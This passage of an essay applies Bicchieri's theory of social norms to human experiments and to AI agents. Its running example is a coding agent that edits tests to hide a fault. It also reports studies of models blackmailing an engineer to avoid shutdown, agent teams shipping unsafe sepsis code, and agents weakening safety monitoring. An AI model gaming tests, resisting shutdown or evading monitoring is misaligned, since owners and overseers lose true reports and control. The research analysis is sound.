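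This doesn't prove that time pressure has no effect, because 65.9% of the players in the hurried groups missed the deadline, and many of them may have had as much time to deliberate as they wanted. A better test would need a time limit that nearly everyone can meet, or a different method.

Researchers have also combined the results of many such experiments. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand analysed 67 studies and found 17.3% more cooperation in conditions that encouraged intuition when players had nothing to gain by cooperating. He found no significant difference when they could gain from it. In *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (2020), Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. They found a smaller overall effect, and no clear effect after excluding six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions.

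Telling someone to follow her emotions is a poor way to test whether she deliberates. It may make her think about the other players' feelings, or suggest that the experimenter wants her to be kind. The remaining experiments are more relevant to Bicchieri's prediction, and on average they don't support it.

Experiments on giving point the same way. *Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants. Making people rely more on intuition had almost no effect on average giving, and further tests gave little evidence that it made some people more generous and others less.

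On average, hurrying or distracting people did not reduce cooperation, which is evidence against the idea that people cooperate only after deliberating. The results are compatible with a driver who tips by default and would have made the same decision if she had thought about it. But they count against the more specific claim that thinking usually makes people less likely to comply.

Cooperation is also an imperfect measure of compliance with norms. A hurried player may contribute because she likes helping people, or because she hasn't understood that she would earn more by keeping her money. Time pressure could lead more players to contribute out of confusion, because they have less time to read the instructions.

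### When the rule is clear

A rule against lying is easier for participants to recognise than a norm of cooperation. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and gets more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody else can tell whether she is lying, but researchers can estimate how many people lie from how many report high numbers. If Bicchieri's prediction is right, people should lie less when they have no time to think.

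In *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues combined studies that encouraged people to rely on intuition, and found no support for the idea that this makes them more honest. People relying on intuition lied more when lying would harm no particular person. When a specific person would lose out, encouraging intuition had no significant effect. Perhaps people in an anonymous task automatically want the money and need to think before they resist it.

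Even this result isn't secure. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues, 2020) reports two preregistered replications of one of the experiments in which time pressure had seemed to increase lying, and neither showed that effect.

The traffic-light task provides some support for Bicchieri, because fewer people waited for green when they first had to answer questions about the cost of waiting. But those questions made people think about money in particular. Questions about why rules matter might have made them wait more often. The questions about cost may also have helped people understand the payoffs better without making them deliberate more.

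What people think about may therefore matter as much as whether they deliberate. Bicchieri accepts that deliberation can lead people toward or away from compliance, so her prediction is hard to test unless researchers can establish what people are thinking about.

### Automatic and responsive to expectations

The evidence that expectations affect compliance comes mostly from experiments in which people read a message or watched others and then had time to choose. Experiments that interfere with deliberation usually don't change participants' expectations. To support Bicchieri's whole account, a single experiment would have to show both that people comply without deliberating and that their compliance changes with what they expect of others.

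Cone and Rand came close to testing this in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014). They varied how long people had to decide and whether the instructions presented a public goods game as a competition. If the description activates a script that people follow automatically, hurried participants should compete more when the game is presented as a competition. Instead, time pressure increased cooperation in the competitive version and had no clear effect in the cooperative one. Cone and Rand conclude that people's intuitions favour cooperation rather than compliance with whatever norm the description suggests.

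That conclusion is a modest problem for Bicchieri. Describing a game as a competition may not be enough to convince people that others think they ought to compete. And larger studies have found little reliable effect of time pressure on cooperation, so a result that appears in only one version of a game needs independent confirmation.

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand used repeated prisoner's dilemmas to get participants used to either cooperating or defecting. For some participants, the interactions were long enough to make cooperation worthwhile, while for others they were so short that defecting paid better. Everyone then played anonymous games with no future rounds. Participants who had got used to cooperating were more generous and trusting, and the difference came mainly from people whose answers to a set of puzzles suggested that they relied on intuition.

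These participants seem to have learned a default and carried it into a new situation, much as the driver carries her tipping habit to another country. The default also depended on how others had recently behaved. But the early rounds could have changed what participants expected of other people, the stored values of cooperating and defecting, or both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether news about other players alone would have changed their behaviour.

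A better experiment would first let people get used to following a norm, then tell half of them that most others no longer follow it or think anyone should. After checking that they understood and believed the news, the experimenter would have half of each group remember a long number while deciding whether to comply. If people can respond to their expectations without deliberating, the news should reduce compliance about equally whether or not they are remembering the number. If they need to deliberate to take the news into account, those remembering the number should be more likely to keep complying despite it.

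## What a machine would need to follow norms this way

The designer of a machine can decide whether it complies with norms automatically and whether its compliance depends on what it expects of others, whereas psychologists have to infer both from people's behaviour. To build a machine that follows norms as Bicchieri describes, the designer would have to turn each part of her theory into something a program can detect, store or calculate.

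A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Suppose a shop owner asks one to fix a website that charges customers the wrong tax. The website comes with tests, short programs that check whether the software gives the right answers, and the agent's training has rewarded it for getting tests to pass. It can repair the tax calculation or edit the tests to accept the wrong tax. Editing the tests is quicker, but it leaves the owner with a broken website and a report that everything works.

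### From the theory to a list of parts

The agent first needs to detect cues. For a coding agent these are mostly text, such as the wording of the request, the name of the test folder, or a comment saying that the shop's accountant supplied the expected figures. If the agent sees only the faulty line of code, it may break a norm it has already learned. Cues also differ between communities. *The Rules We Live By* contrasts Italian beach posters, which ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, with Swedish appeals to protect "our" environment.

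The agent must then classify the job. Editing a test is cheating if the owner wants the code repaired, but it is what she wants if the tax rate has changed and the tests still use the old one. Under Bicchieri's formula, a request with a similarity of 0.8 to a typical repair and 0.2 to a typical test update has an 80% chance of being classified as a repair. If the owner writes only "please get the tests passing again", both similarities might be 0.5, and the agent is as likely to pick the wrong script as the right one.

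A script for repairing a program might be to read the complaint, reproduce the fault, change the program, run the tests and tell the owner what changed. Nobody minds if the agent skips reproducing an obvious fault, but the owner could fairly complain if it altered the tests' expected answers or gave her a false report. A record of what programmers usually do doesn't show which steps are obligatory, so the script has to mark them.

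For the obligatory steps, the agent needs to estimate how many people in its reference network leave the tests alone and how many think the agent should. It has to keep the two estimates separate because either can change without the other. It also needs to know who belongs to the network.

The agent's preference must then depend on these estimates. A preference here is just whatever ranks the agent's options, and need not involve any feelings. Suppose that passing the tests is worth 10 to the agent and an honest repair has a 40% chance of success, so that trying one is worth 4 on average. Editing the tests always works but costs the owner 12. Adapting Bicchieri's utility function gives:

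*value of editing the tests = 10 − s × k × 12*

The switch *s* is 1 if both estimates are high enough and 0 otherwise. Any *k* above 0.5 makes the honest repair the better choice when *s* is 1, but if *s* is 0, the agent edits the tests however large its *k* is.

The machine also needs something to interrupt the script, as temptation or seeing someone break the norm can for people. The coding agent could stop if it was unsure how to classify the job, if several repairs had failed, or if it found that somebody had already altered the tests. Bicchieri suspects that deliberation often makes people less likely to comply, so it might be safer for the agent to ask the owner than to decide alone.

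### Norm networks for robots

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) starts from a definition close to Bicchieri's, in which a norm exists only if enough people follow an instruction and demand that others follow it. An agent complies only if it knows both facts and follows the instruction because of them, so a robot that merely copies its neighbours is not complying.

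One proposed design represents norms as a network. Each node is an instruction with a number for how strongly the community demands it, from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). Links between nodes record how likely two norms are to become active in the same context, so entering a library should activate many related norms together.

A robot could recognise the library first and then look up its norms. Alternatively, each object could activate its own norm, and the robot would end up with the right set of norms because those objects usually occur together. For the coding agent, a file labelled "tests" could activate the norm against changing the expected answers without the agent having to classify the job. But the file would also activate that norm when the owner wanted the tests updated.

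People seem to associate scenes with particular norms. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) showed participants photographs of everyday scenes and gave them a minute to list what one is allowed to do there. Of the 56 leading answers for eight scenes, only 5 appeared for more than one scene. Other participants, asked whether particular actions were allowed in a scene, accepted 97.2% of those listed for that scene, taking about 1.1 seconds each, but only 66.1% of those listed for other scenes. This is evidence that scenes bring norms to mind, but the study did not test whether people then follow them.

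To let a machine learn norms from uncertain evidence, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give each norm a range instead of a single probability. The lower bound is the share of the evidence that supports the norm, and the upper bound is the share that doesn't contradict it. An agent that knows nothing starts with a range of 0 to 1 and updates both bounds after each observation:

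*new bound = weight on the past × old bound + weight on the new evidence × what the evidence indicates*

Suppose each new observation has a weight of 0.1. If the coding agent sees a reviewer approve an edited test, its range for "editing tests is allowed" becomes 0.1 to 1. If the next reviewer objects, the range becomes 0.09 to 0.9. The range narrows as evidence builds up, and its midpoint shows whether the evidence favors the rule.

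Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle tried this on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom and learned from survey answers about each place. One agent always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the door. In the survey, 42% of people said that talking was allowed in the library. After a single run, the first agent's range was 0.27 to 0.64, which includes the survey figure, and the second's was 0.57 to 0.78, which doesn't. The second agent had become more certain and less accurate because it counted some of the same evidence towards both rooms. A coding agent that confused repairs with updates could likewise become confident that editing tests is fairly acceptable during both.

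The learning algorithm also fails to distinguish between Bicchieri's two expectations. It treats a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing the rule of silence, so it would treat a programmer who edits the tests as thinking this is allowed. Malle and colleagues distinguish how common compliance is from how strongly people demand it. But one formal version they describe represents how common compliance is as uncertainty about how strongly people demand it, so it cannot represent a norm that everyone clearly demands and hardly anyone follows.

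Learning norms by watching people also has limits. When people obey a prohibition, such as the rule against staring, there is nothing to see. It can also be unclear which behaviour follows a norm. Malle and colleagues imagine a hot day at the beach, where many people queue for ice cream and many eat it, but only the queueing follows a norm.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, suggest a way around this. They model norms as constraints that different people share in the same situation, and find that the model predicts people's inferences about norms well. Suppose that 40% of hurried programmers would edit the tests if there were no norm against it, and 5% would if there were. An agent that starts out 50% sure that the norm exists, and then sees ten hurried programmers leave the tests alone, should be about 99% sure. It still wouldn't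 know whether the programmers approve of the norm or are only afraid of losing their jobs.

More recent work also emphasizes context. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) points out that a request for "a mug" means a clean one if the person wants a drink, but may mean a dirty one if they are cleaning up. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) argues that agents must be able to reason about norms as well as learn them, so that a voice assistant would know why it shouldn't announce the weather to someone who is asleep.

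### Learning from punishment

An agent can also learn what a group disapproves of by watching whom its members punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built software agents for two simulated worlds. In one, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting only one colour. But half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, and all gained more from eating than from planting. They could punish one another with a beam that froze its target for a while, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target.

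Each agent had a classifier, trained on every punishment in the group, that predicted whether others would punish the behaviour in front of it. The agent then received an extra reward or penalty:

- a bonus for punishing someone when the classifier put the chance of group disapproval at 50% or more
- a penalty for punishing anyone else
- nothing if it didn't punish

Groups of these agents were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more than groups without the classifier, even after subtracting the penalties they received. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, so the same process can establish bad norms as well as good ones.

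For a coding agent, reviewers' complaints could take the place of the punishment beam. But the agents in the simulation learned to comply in order to avoid punishment, which is closer to fear than to accepting other people's expectations as legitimate. The classifier also counted every missed opportunity to punish as approval. A coding agent trained this way would count a reviewer's failure to notice an edited test as approval of the edit.

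Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifier from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in their second world, where agents had to clean up pollution, the group's earnings rose at first and then fell. They couldn't establish why. The classifier may have learned from stray punishments to label cooperating agents as disapproved. Or it may have forgotten the rule once the norm succeeded and there was no misbehaviour left to punish, which let the misbehaviour return.

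If the classifier did forget, an agent that learns only from punishment may be unable to distinguish a norm that nobody breaks from one that nobody cares about. Freezing the classifier prevents forgetting, but it would also stop the classifier from detecting when people really had abandoned a norm.

### Completing a pattern

A language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, may not need a separate store of norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats norm-following as completing a pattern from context. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues present a more recent version in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), mainly as a theory of human behaviour in which a language model stands in for part of the brain.

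In this model, an agent starts with a description of what it observes and adds the most relevant memories. It then works out what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. The agent adds each answer to the text from which its language model generates the next one, and the last answer is the action. It stores the whole sequence as a new memory.

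The coding agent's answers might be "a repair", "a careful engineer" and "fix the calculation and leave the tests alone". If its second answer were "a contestant who wants the top score", its third might well be different.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which an agent can put into words and retrieve from memory, from implicit norms, which training has built into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. For a coding agent, an instruction not to edit the tests is an explicit norm. If the agent has seen enough examples of bugs being fixed honestly in training, it may leave the tests alone without any instruction.

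The theory has no utility function, so it has no conditional preference in Bicchieri's sense, but it defines something similar. An agent is sensitive to convention if it becomes more likely to take an action as we replace more of its memories of people doing something else with memories of people taking that action. If the coding agent remembers 100 repairs in which programmers left the tests alone, it should be more likely to edit the tests when we change 40 of those memories to show programmers editing them, and more likely still when we change 80. Memories of people criticising an action make the agent less likely to take it.

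This makes it easy to build an agent whose compliance depends on other people, but hard to control whether it depends on what they do or what they approve of. The agent receives evidence of both as text, and the theory doesn't determine which the agent will follow when they conflict.

Leibo and colleagues expect a norm in the weights to win when it conflicts with one in the context. They compare this to how training changes a model's behaviour more robustly than instructions do. They also expect such a norm to change through repetition, not argument. A coding agent with the testing norm in its weights would therefore comply quickly but be slow to adjust when told that a project had abandoned its tests, much like the driver who keeps tipping abroad because of a stored value.

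Leibo and colleagues also propose using uncertainty as a signal to deliberate. When two incompatible actions are both likely, the agent can reason at greater length. The usual measure of this uncertainty is *entropy*, which is 1 bit if the agent is equally likely to fix the program or edit the tests, and about 0.29 bits if the chances are 95% and 5%. But entropy detects conflict between actions, not wrongdoing, since it is just as low for an agent that is 95% likely to edit the tests as for one that is 95% likely to leave them alone.

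Longer reasoning does not always help. Leibo and colleagues describe how someone might correctly calculate a result that contradicts his politics and then find reasons to dismiss it. Similarly, a coding agent could conclude, after several failed attempts to fix its code, that the test must be out of date.

They argue that their theory is simpler than its rivals because pattern completion explains everything that utility functions explain. But a model that can learn almost any pattern rules out very little. To predict what the coding agent will do, we would still need to know what its training and memories contain.

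### Should a machine stop complying when others cheat?

Suppose the coding agent finds in the project's history that other AI agents passed the tests by editing them in 30 of the last 50 repairs. If it complies conditionally and counts those agents as part of its reference network, it will now edit the tests too, whereas an agent that complies unconditionally will keep making honest repairs.

Security is one reason for an agent to comply unconditionally. Anyone who can write to the project's history can plant false evidence that everybody cheats, and an agent that ignores such evidence is much harder to corrupt. Its behaviour is also easier to predict, and its honest repairs give others a reason to expect honesty.

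Copies of the same agent make the danger worse. People differ in how much cheating they will tolerate before they join in, and some never do. A thousand copies of one coding agent might all have the same threshold. If each starts cheating once more than a fifth of the others do, a rise in cheating from 19% to 21% could lead all of them to cheat.

A conditional agent also needs a reference network, meaning those whose conduct and opinions matter to its choices. A person already has one, but a machine's designer has to choose it. Other AI agents are a poor choice if many of them cheat. Users are better, but a contractor in a hurry might be happy for the agent to make the tests pass even if that harms his client. The company that developed the agent can set general rules, but it knows little about how a particular project works.

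An agent that complies unconditionally, on the other hand, can't tell when a norm has lapsed. If a team once wanted a written summary of every change but stopped reading the summaries two years ago, the agent wastes time by continuing to write them. New programmers see the summaries, conclude that the team still wants them, and start writing their own. An agent like this could help keep alive a norm that everybody privately dislikes, as the women in Bicchieri's example do when they wear the veil. It would also serve people badly when it moved between projects with different customs.

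But a norm can still hold even when people break it. The shop owner still wants honest tests, no matter how many agents have cheated. A conditional agent that looks only at behaviour will therefore make the opposite mistake and conclude that a norm no longer holds when it does.

One solution is to make the agent's compliance depend on what people approve of rather than on how many of them comply. This departs from Bicchieri's theory and from the behaviour of the dictators in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment, who gave more weight to what others did, but a designer need not copy that weakness.

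Malle and colleagues recommend that designers build in some legal, moral and social norms and let the agent learn others and update those it has. They argue that learning alone is too slow and risky, partly because the best communities for training a machine are those where nearly everyone complies, and people there express disapproval least often. Their proposal is mostly about where an agent's norms should come from, and it leaves open which norms should be conditional, since both built-in and learned norms can be either conditional or rigid.

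Different norms probably call for different conditions:

| What the norm requires of the coding agent | When the agent should comply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name files the way the rest of the project does | While most others do | It is a convention, and following it alone helps nobody |
| Take turns on a shared computer | While most others do and think one should, allowing for a few breaches | If nobody else takes turns, restraint only delays the owner's repair |
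| Write a summary of every change | While the readers want one | The summary is useful to them whether or not other programmers write theirs |
| Never edit a test to hide a fault | Always | The owner and her customers rely on the result |

Even the last of these needs cues and a classifier, because the agent must tell whether an edit hides a fault or corrects an outdated test. The owner can settle this by confirming that the tax rate has changed. If it hasn't, her permission to edit the tests wouldn't be enough, because her customers would still be paying the wrong tax.

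## Whether language models already follow norms by cue and expectation

Today's language models may have picked up parts of the process Bicchieri describes, though nobody designed them to, because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people follow norms, break them and complain when others break them. A model might recognise which norm applies and still ignore it. It might also follow a norm whenever a certain word appears, regardless of what others do or think. A model would have something like a conditional preference only if its compliance changed with evidence about what others do and approve of.

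### Recognising the norm

Abrams and colleagues turned their example of the ambiguous mug into a test called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). Each item describes a room, a task and five to eight objects, and someone asks for an object in words that fit more than one of them. If a person who is cooking says "hand me the spatula", the expected answer is a clean spatula. The researchers wrote 120 scenes and showed them to 210 people. They kept the 51 scenes where the expected object won or tied the vote, and used a program to generate 9,000 variations.

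They then tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small. Given only the description, the models picked the expected object in 45% of scenes on average, and the best model, GPT-4.1, did so in 57%. Adding a precise description in formal logic made little difference. When the prompt also listed the norms, the average rose to 71% and GPT-4.1 reached 99.6%.

GPT-4.1 could therefore apply almost any norm on the list, but it often failed to apply the right one unprompted. It seems to have been like a traveller who knows about tipping but doesn't think of it abroad. But the list also showed what the test was about, and the expected answers were not obvious to people either. In the 51 original scenes, people chose only the expected object in about half of their answers, and chose it along with other objects in another third. A score of 57% is not clearly worse than a person's, and newer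 models may well do better.

Models also differ in which norm they apply. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) reports that current models use a wide range of norms when they judge whether someone behaved well. Earlier and smaller models tend to use the simple rule that cooperating is good and defecting is bad. These results concern only the recognition of norms, because a model that judges other people's cooperation sensibly may still not cooperate itself.

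### Words that set off cooperation

The clearest evidence that cues affect what models do comes from the prisoner's dilemma. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) had four openly available models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. The study then changed how the game was presented but kept its structure. The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated when the models answered without reasoning first.

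| Presentation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a prisoner's dilemma, with moves called Cooperate and Defect | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed, with rescaled payoffs and the same two words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the moves had their usual names, but no longer did so reliably when the names changed. In six other social dilemmas with neutral labels and random payoffs, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The smallest model reacted to a different cue, nearly always defecting when the prompt named the game but cooperating when the same kind of choice appeared as an ordinary task.

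This is a very pure case of activation by cue. But a norm of cooperation should apply to the game whatever the moves are called, so a model that understood the situation would have had the same reason to choose Circle. Bicchieri's driver first works out what kind of place she is in, a step the models seem to have skipped by responding directly to the word.

When the larger models reasoned step by step before choosing, they mostly defected. This result fits Bicchieri's suspicion that deliberation reduces compliance, and fits it better than the results of experiments in which people had to decide quickly. However, the prompt for the named game stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, and a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to use that hint. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested removing the statement only on models that answered directly, where it made almost no difference.

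Payoff numbers can also act as a cue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) put models into realistic scenarios with the structure of well-known games. Across 14 models, adding explicit payoffs lowered by 10.6 percentage points the share of choices that were best for everyone. When given only the payoffs, the vast majority of models defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps the numbers make the task look like an exercise in game theory, where defecting is the textbook answer.

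Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a community project with members making investments. Llama-3.3-70B remained highly cooperative. o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, contributed moderately more than before but still tended to free-ride. Differences between models can evidently outweigh a change in wording.

The language of the prompt may also be a cue. In the ten-round public goods games in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), the models' cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. The models could have learned different expectations from Vietnamese text, or they could just be worse at Vietnamese.

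### Do models respond to what others do and expect?

The larger models' cooperation depended on the other player. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired different models, any two of the three larger ones cooperated in every round. But when one of them played Llama-3-8B, which usually defects, both soon settled into defection. GPT-4 is even less forgiving. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that GPT-4 switched to permanent defection after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated afterwards.

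So models do respond to what a partner does. A conditional follower would stop cooperating with a defector, but so would a player who cared only about points, because defecting against a defector earns 1 point and cooperating earns none. The games also contain no information about what anyone thinks a player ought to do.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of other people's opinions. The researchers told a model it was at a 20-person meeting to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference, such as the apple, and said that the colleagues it had asked preferred the banana. The researchers then changed one sentence at a time and measured how often the model voted with its colleagues.

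Four of the six models went along with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review than when it wouldn't. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot but reacted strongly to the performance review. Four models also conformed more when they would go on working with the same people. (Llama-3.1-70B already conformed every time in the public ballot, so it couldn't show any increase.)

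Bito and colleagues call this normative conformity, a term from social psychology for going along with a group in order to be accepted. This differs slightly from what Bicchieri means by following a norm, because the colleagues in the prompt liked bananas, but nothing suggested that they thought anyone *ought* to vote for one. The experiment also varied who would see the vote and what might follow from it, while keeping the colleagues' opinions the same. A model that conforms in public but not in secret resembles the trustees in Rome who kept the money when they could hide it. A follower who accepted others' expectations as legitimate would comply in secret too.

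The sample is also smaller than it looks. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but they set most of the models to answer with little or no randomness. Under those settings, a repeated prompt yields nearly the same answer each time, so testing more agendas and wordings would have been more informative than repeating the same prompts.

There is fair evidence that models react to others' behaviour and to being observed. But none of these experiments gave models separate information about what others had done and what others approved of, as Bicchieri and Xiao did with players in a dictator game, so they don't test whether models need both of Bicchieri's expectations before they comply.

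### What people expect of a model

To act on people's normative expectations, a model would need to know what people expect of *it*. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used Krupka and Weber's method of paid ratings to ask 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate various choices were in the dictator and ultimatum games.

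In the dictator game, 1,153 British participants rated the appropriateness of every way of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Some rated splits made by a person, and others rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an equal split as most appropriate, but 8 of the 11 possible splits received lower ratings when the model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was largest for giving £4 (0.21) and was 0.20 for an equal split. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over all £10 when the dictator was a model as when it was a person.

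People therefore seem to apply the same basic norm to a model but judge it more severely. Part of that severity may be aimed at the person who delegated the choice, who might seem lazy or evasive. Niszczota and Antoniou didn't test delegation to another person, so they can't separate dislike of machines from dislike of delegation.

In the ultimatum game, which had 1,505 American participants, people considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but the difference was clear only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. For stingy offers, the source made no significant difference. Perhaps people think refusing a stingy offer is so reasonable that its source hardly matters, whereas refusing a generous offer from a person would be rude. When the model refused an offer, participants judged it much as they judged a person, so they apparently don't mind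 a machine enforcing a norm of fairness on someone's behalf.

A model that had learned human norms perfectly from text could still misjudge what people expect of it, because most of that text is about what people owe each other. For example, people think it is worse for a language model to offer £4 out of £10 than for a person to do so.

### Training a model to comply

After a model has learned norms from text, developers train it further, and some of the results show how closely its good behaviour can depend on the setting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other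 than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that without the name, the model falls back on what it has read about how AIs behave, much of it science fiction. The name seems to act as a situational cue for the behaviour Anthropic trained.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and why it was declining to do wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave good advice produced the same improvement, although the AI had no dilemma of its own.

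Training a model to give advice also carried over better to other situations. That model did best on a broader check for misbehaviour, while training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly improved scores on the test. In terms of scripts, the model trained to give advice had learned something it could apply to new scenes, whereas the other had learned what to do in one kind of scene.

Such transfer is far from certain. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

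Whether an act breaks a rule also affects what a model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, which researchers described in 2025, the training instructions permit a certain exploit. Suppose a coding agent earns rewards by editing tests. If its instructions forbid the edits or don't mention them, the agent may learn that it is the kind of system that cheats, and later cheat in other ways. If the instructions allow the edits, they no longer break a rule, and the agent is less likely to become dishonest elsewhere. The model has evidently learned to treat permitted acts differently from forbidden ones, which any norm-follower must be able to do.

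All of this is closer to Parsons's account than to Bicchieri's. The aim is a model that refuses to blackmail anyone no matter how many other AIs do it, and none of these experiments changed what the model believed about others. The experiments show that training can strengthen compliance and extend it to new situations, but not whether the model would still comply if it learned that everyone else had stopped.

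### Agents in teams

An agent that behaves well alone may behave worse among copies of itself. Shen, Zhu and colleagues first reported the problem in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so they had to decide how much safety to give up. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

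With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for the other two models. The gap didn't always grow with ability. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

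Another model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Agents in teams behaved much like Latané and Darley's bystanders. They were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for the news recommender.

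Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to restore the single agent's behaviour. Across the five models, the improvements over an ordinary team in the sepsis task were as follows:

| Change to the team | Extra share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One coder is the safety lead, and the manager writes a safety specification | 32 points |
| One coder is the safety lead | 26 points |
| The manager writes a safety specification | 15 points |
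| All agents share a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |

For comparison, a single agent caught 24 points more than an ordinary team. The specification alone did not help consistently across models. Two other measures did not reliably help either: having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

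In that last failure, the agents were told explicitly what they ought to do, but this had little effect when all the others had been told the same thing. Their roles seem to have mattered more. An agent in the role of coder finishes its own module, just as the customer pays and the waiter clears the table in the restaurant script, and nobody's role includes checking the whole. The safety lead had a different role and permission to change any file, so its authority may have helped as much as its duty.

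Nobody asked the agents what they expected of each other. But if they left the checking to others because they assumed that someone would do it, they acted like bystanders, and their expectations had the opposite effect from the one Bicchieri describes. Her conditional follower does her share because she expects others to do theirs. Agents can also misjudge what their instructions allow. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

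### Reproducing text or following a norm?

A sceptic can explain most of these results without assuming that models have any preference about norms. People write that they cooperate with cooperators, conform when their boss is watching and leave problems to colleagues. A model trained to continue such text will do the same when a prompt resembles it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that similar behaviour need not come from similar thinking. The cooperation that disappeared when the moves were renamed Circle and Square is a good example.

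*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes this reading precise. It starts from Westra and Andrews's idea that a community's reactions keep a norm going. But in many conformity experiments, the model's companions are only lines in a prompt, so they can't answer, reward or punish anyone. The people who wrote the training text once maintained the conformity through their reactions to each other, but the models that now display it do not. Anagnou and Salge call such conformity an *emulated regularity*.

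They propose three tests for a group of interacting agents. The first is whether the agents come to behave more alike. The second is whether the pattern disappears when the agents can no longer reward and punish each other, which would mean they were actively maintaining it. The third is whether similar groups settle on different patterns when the experiment is restarted. If every group settles on the same pattern, the models' shared biases or the structure of the situation may have produced it.

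Anagnou and Salge apply these tests to an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, in which 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each group settled on a shared name, and the name varied between groups, so the result passes as a norm. Bicchieri would call it a convention, since matching is in each agent's interest. The prompt also told the agents to collect points, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have cared about without that instruction.

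Removing rewards and punishments is a good test of whether agents maintain a pattern, but it can't settle whether they have conditional preferences. Agents that keep to a rule after sanctions end might only be copying old text. To test for conditional preferences, a researcher has to change what the agents expect, just as with people.

Suppose several agents share a computer with four processors. Each finishes its own job sooner by using all four, but the group gets more done if everyone leaves one free for urgent work. A researcher makes this a rule and gives it a meaningless name, so that no familiar word can trigger the behaviour. The agents then find records of how others used the computer and, separately, messages about what those agents think one ought to do.

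| What the records and messages show | Agent with a conditional preference | Agent that copies behaviour | Agent that follows the rule regardless |
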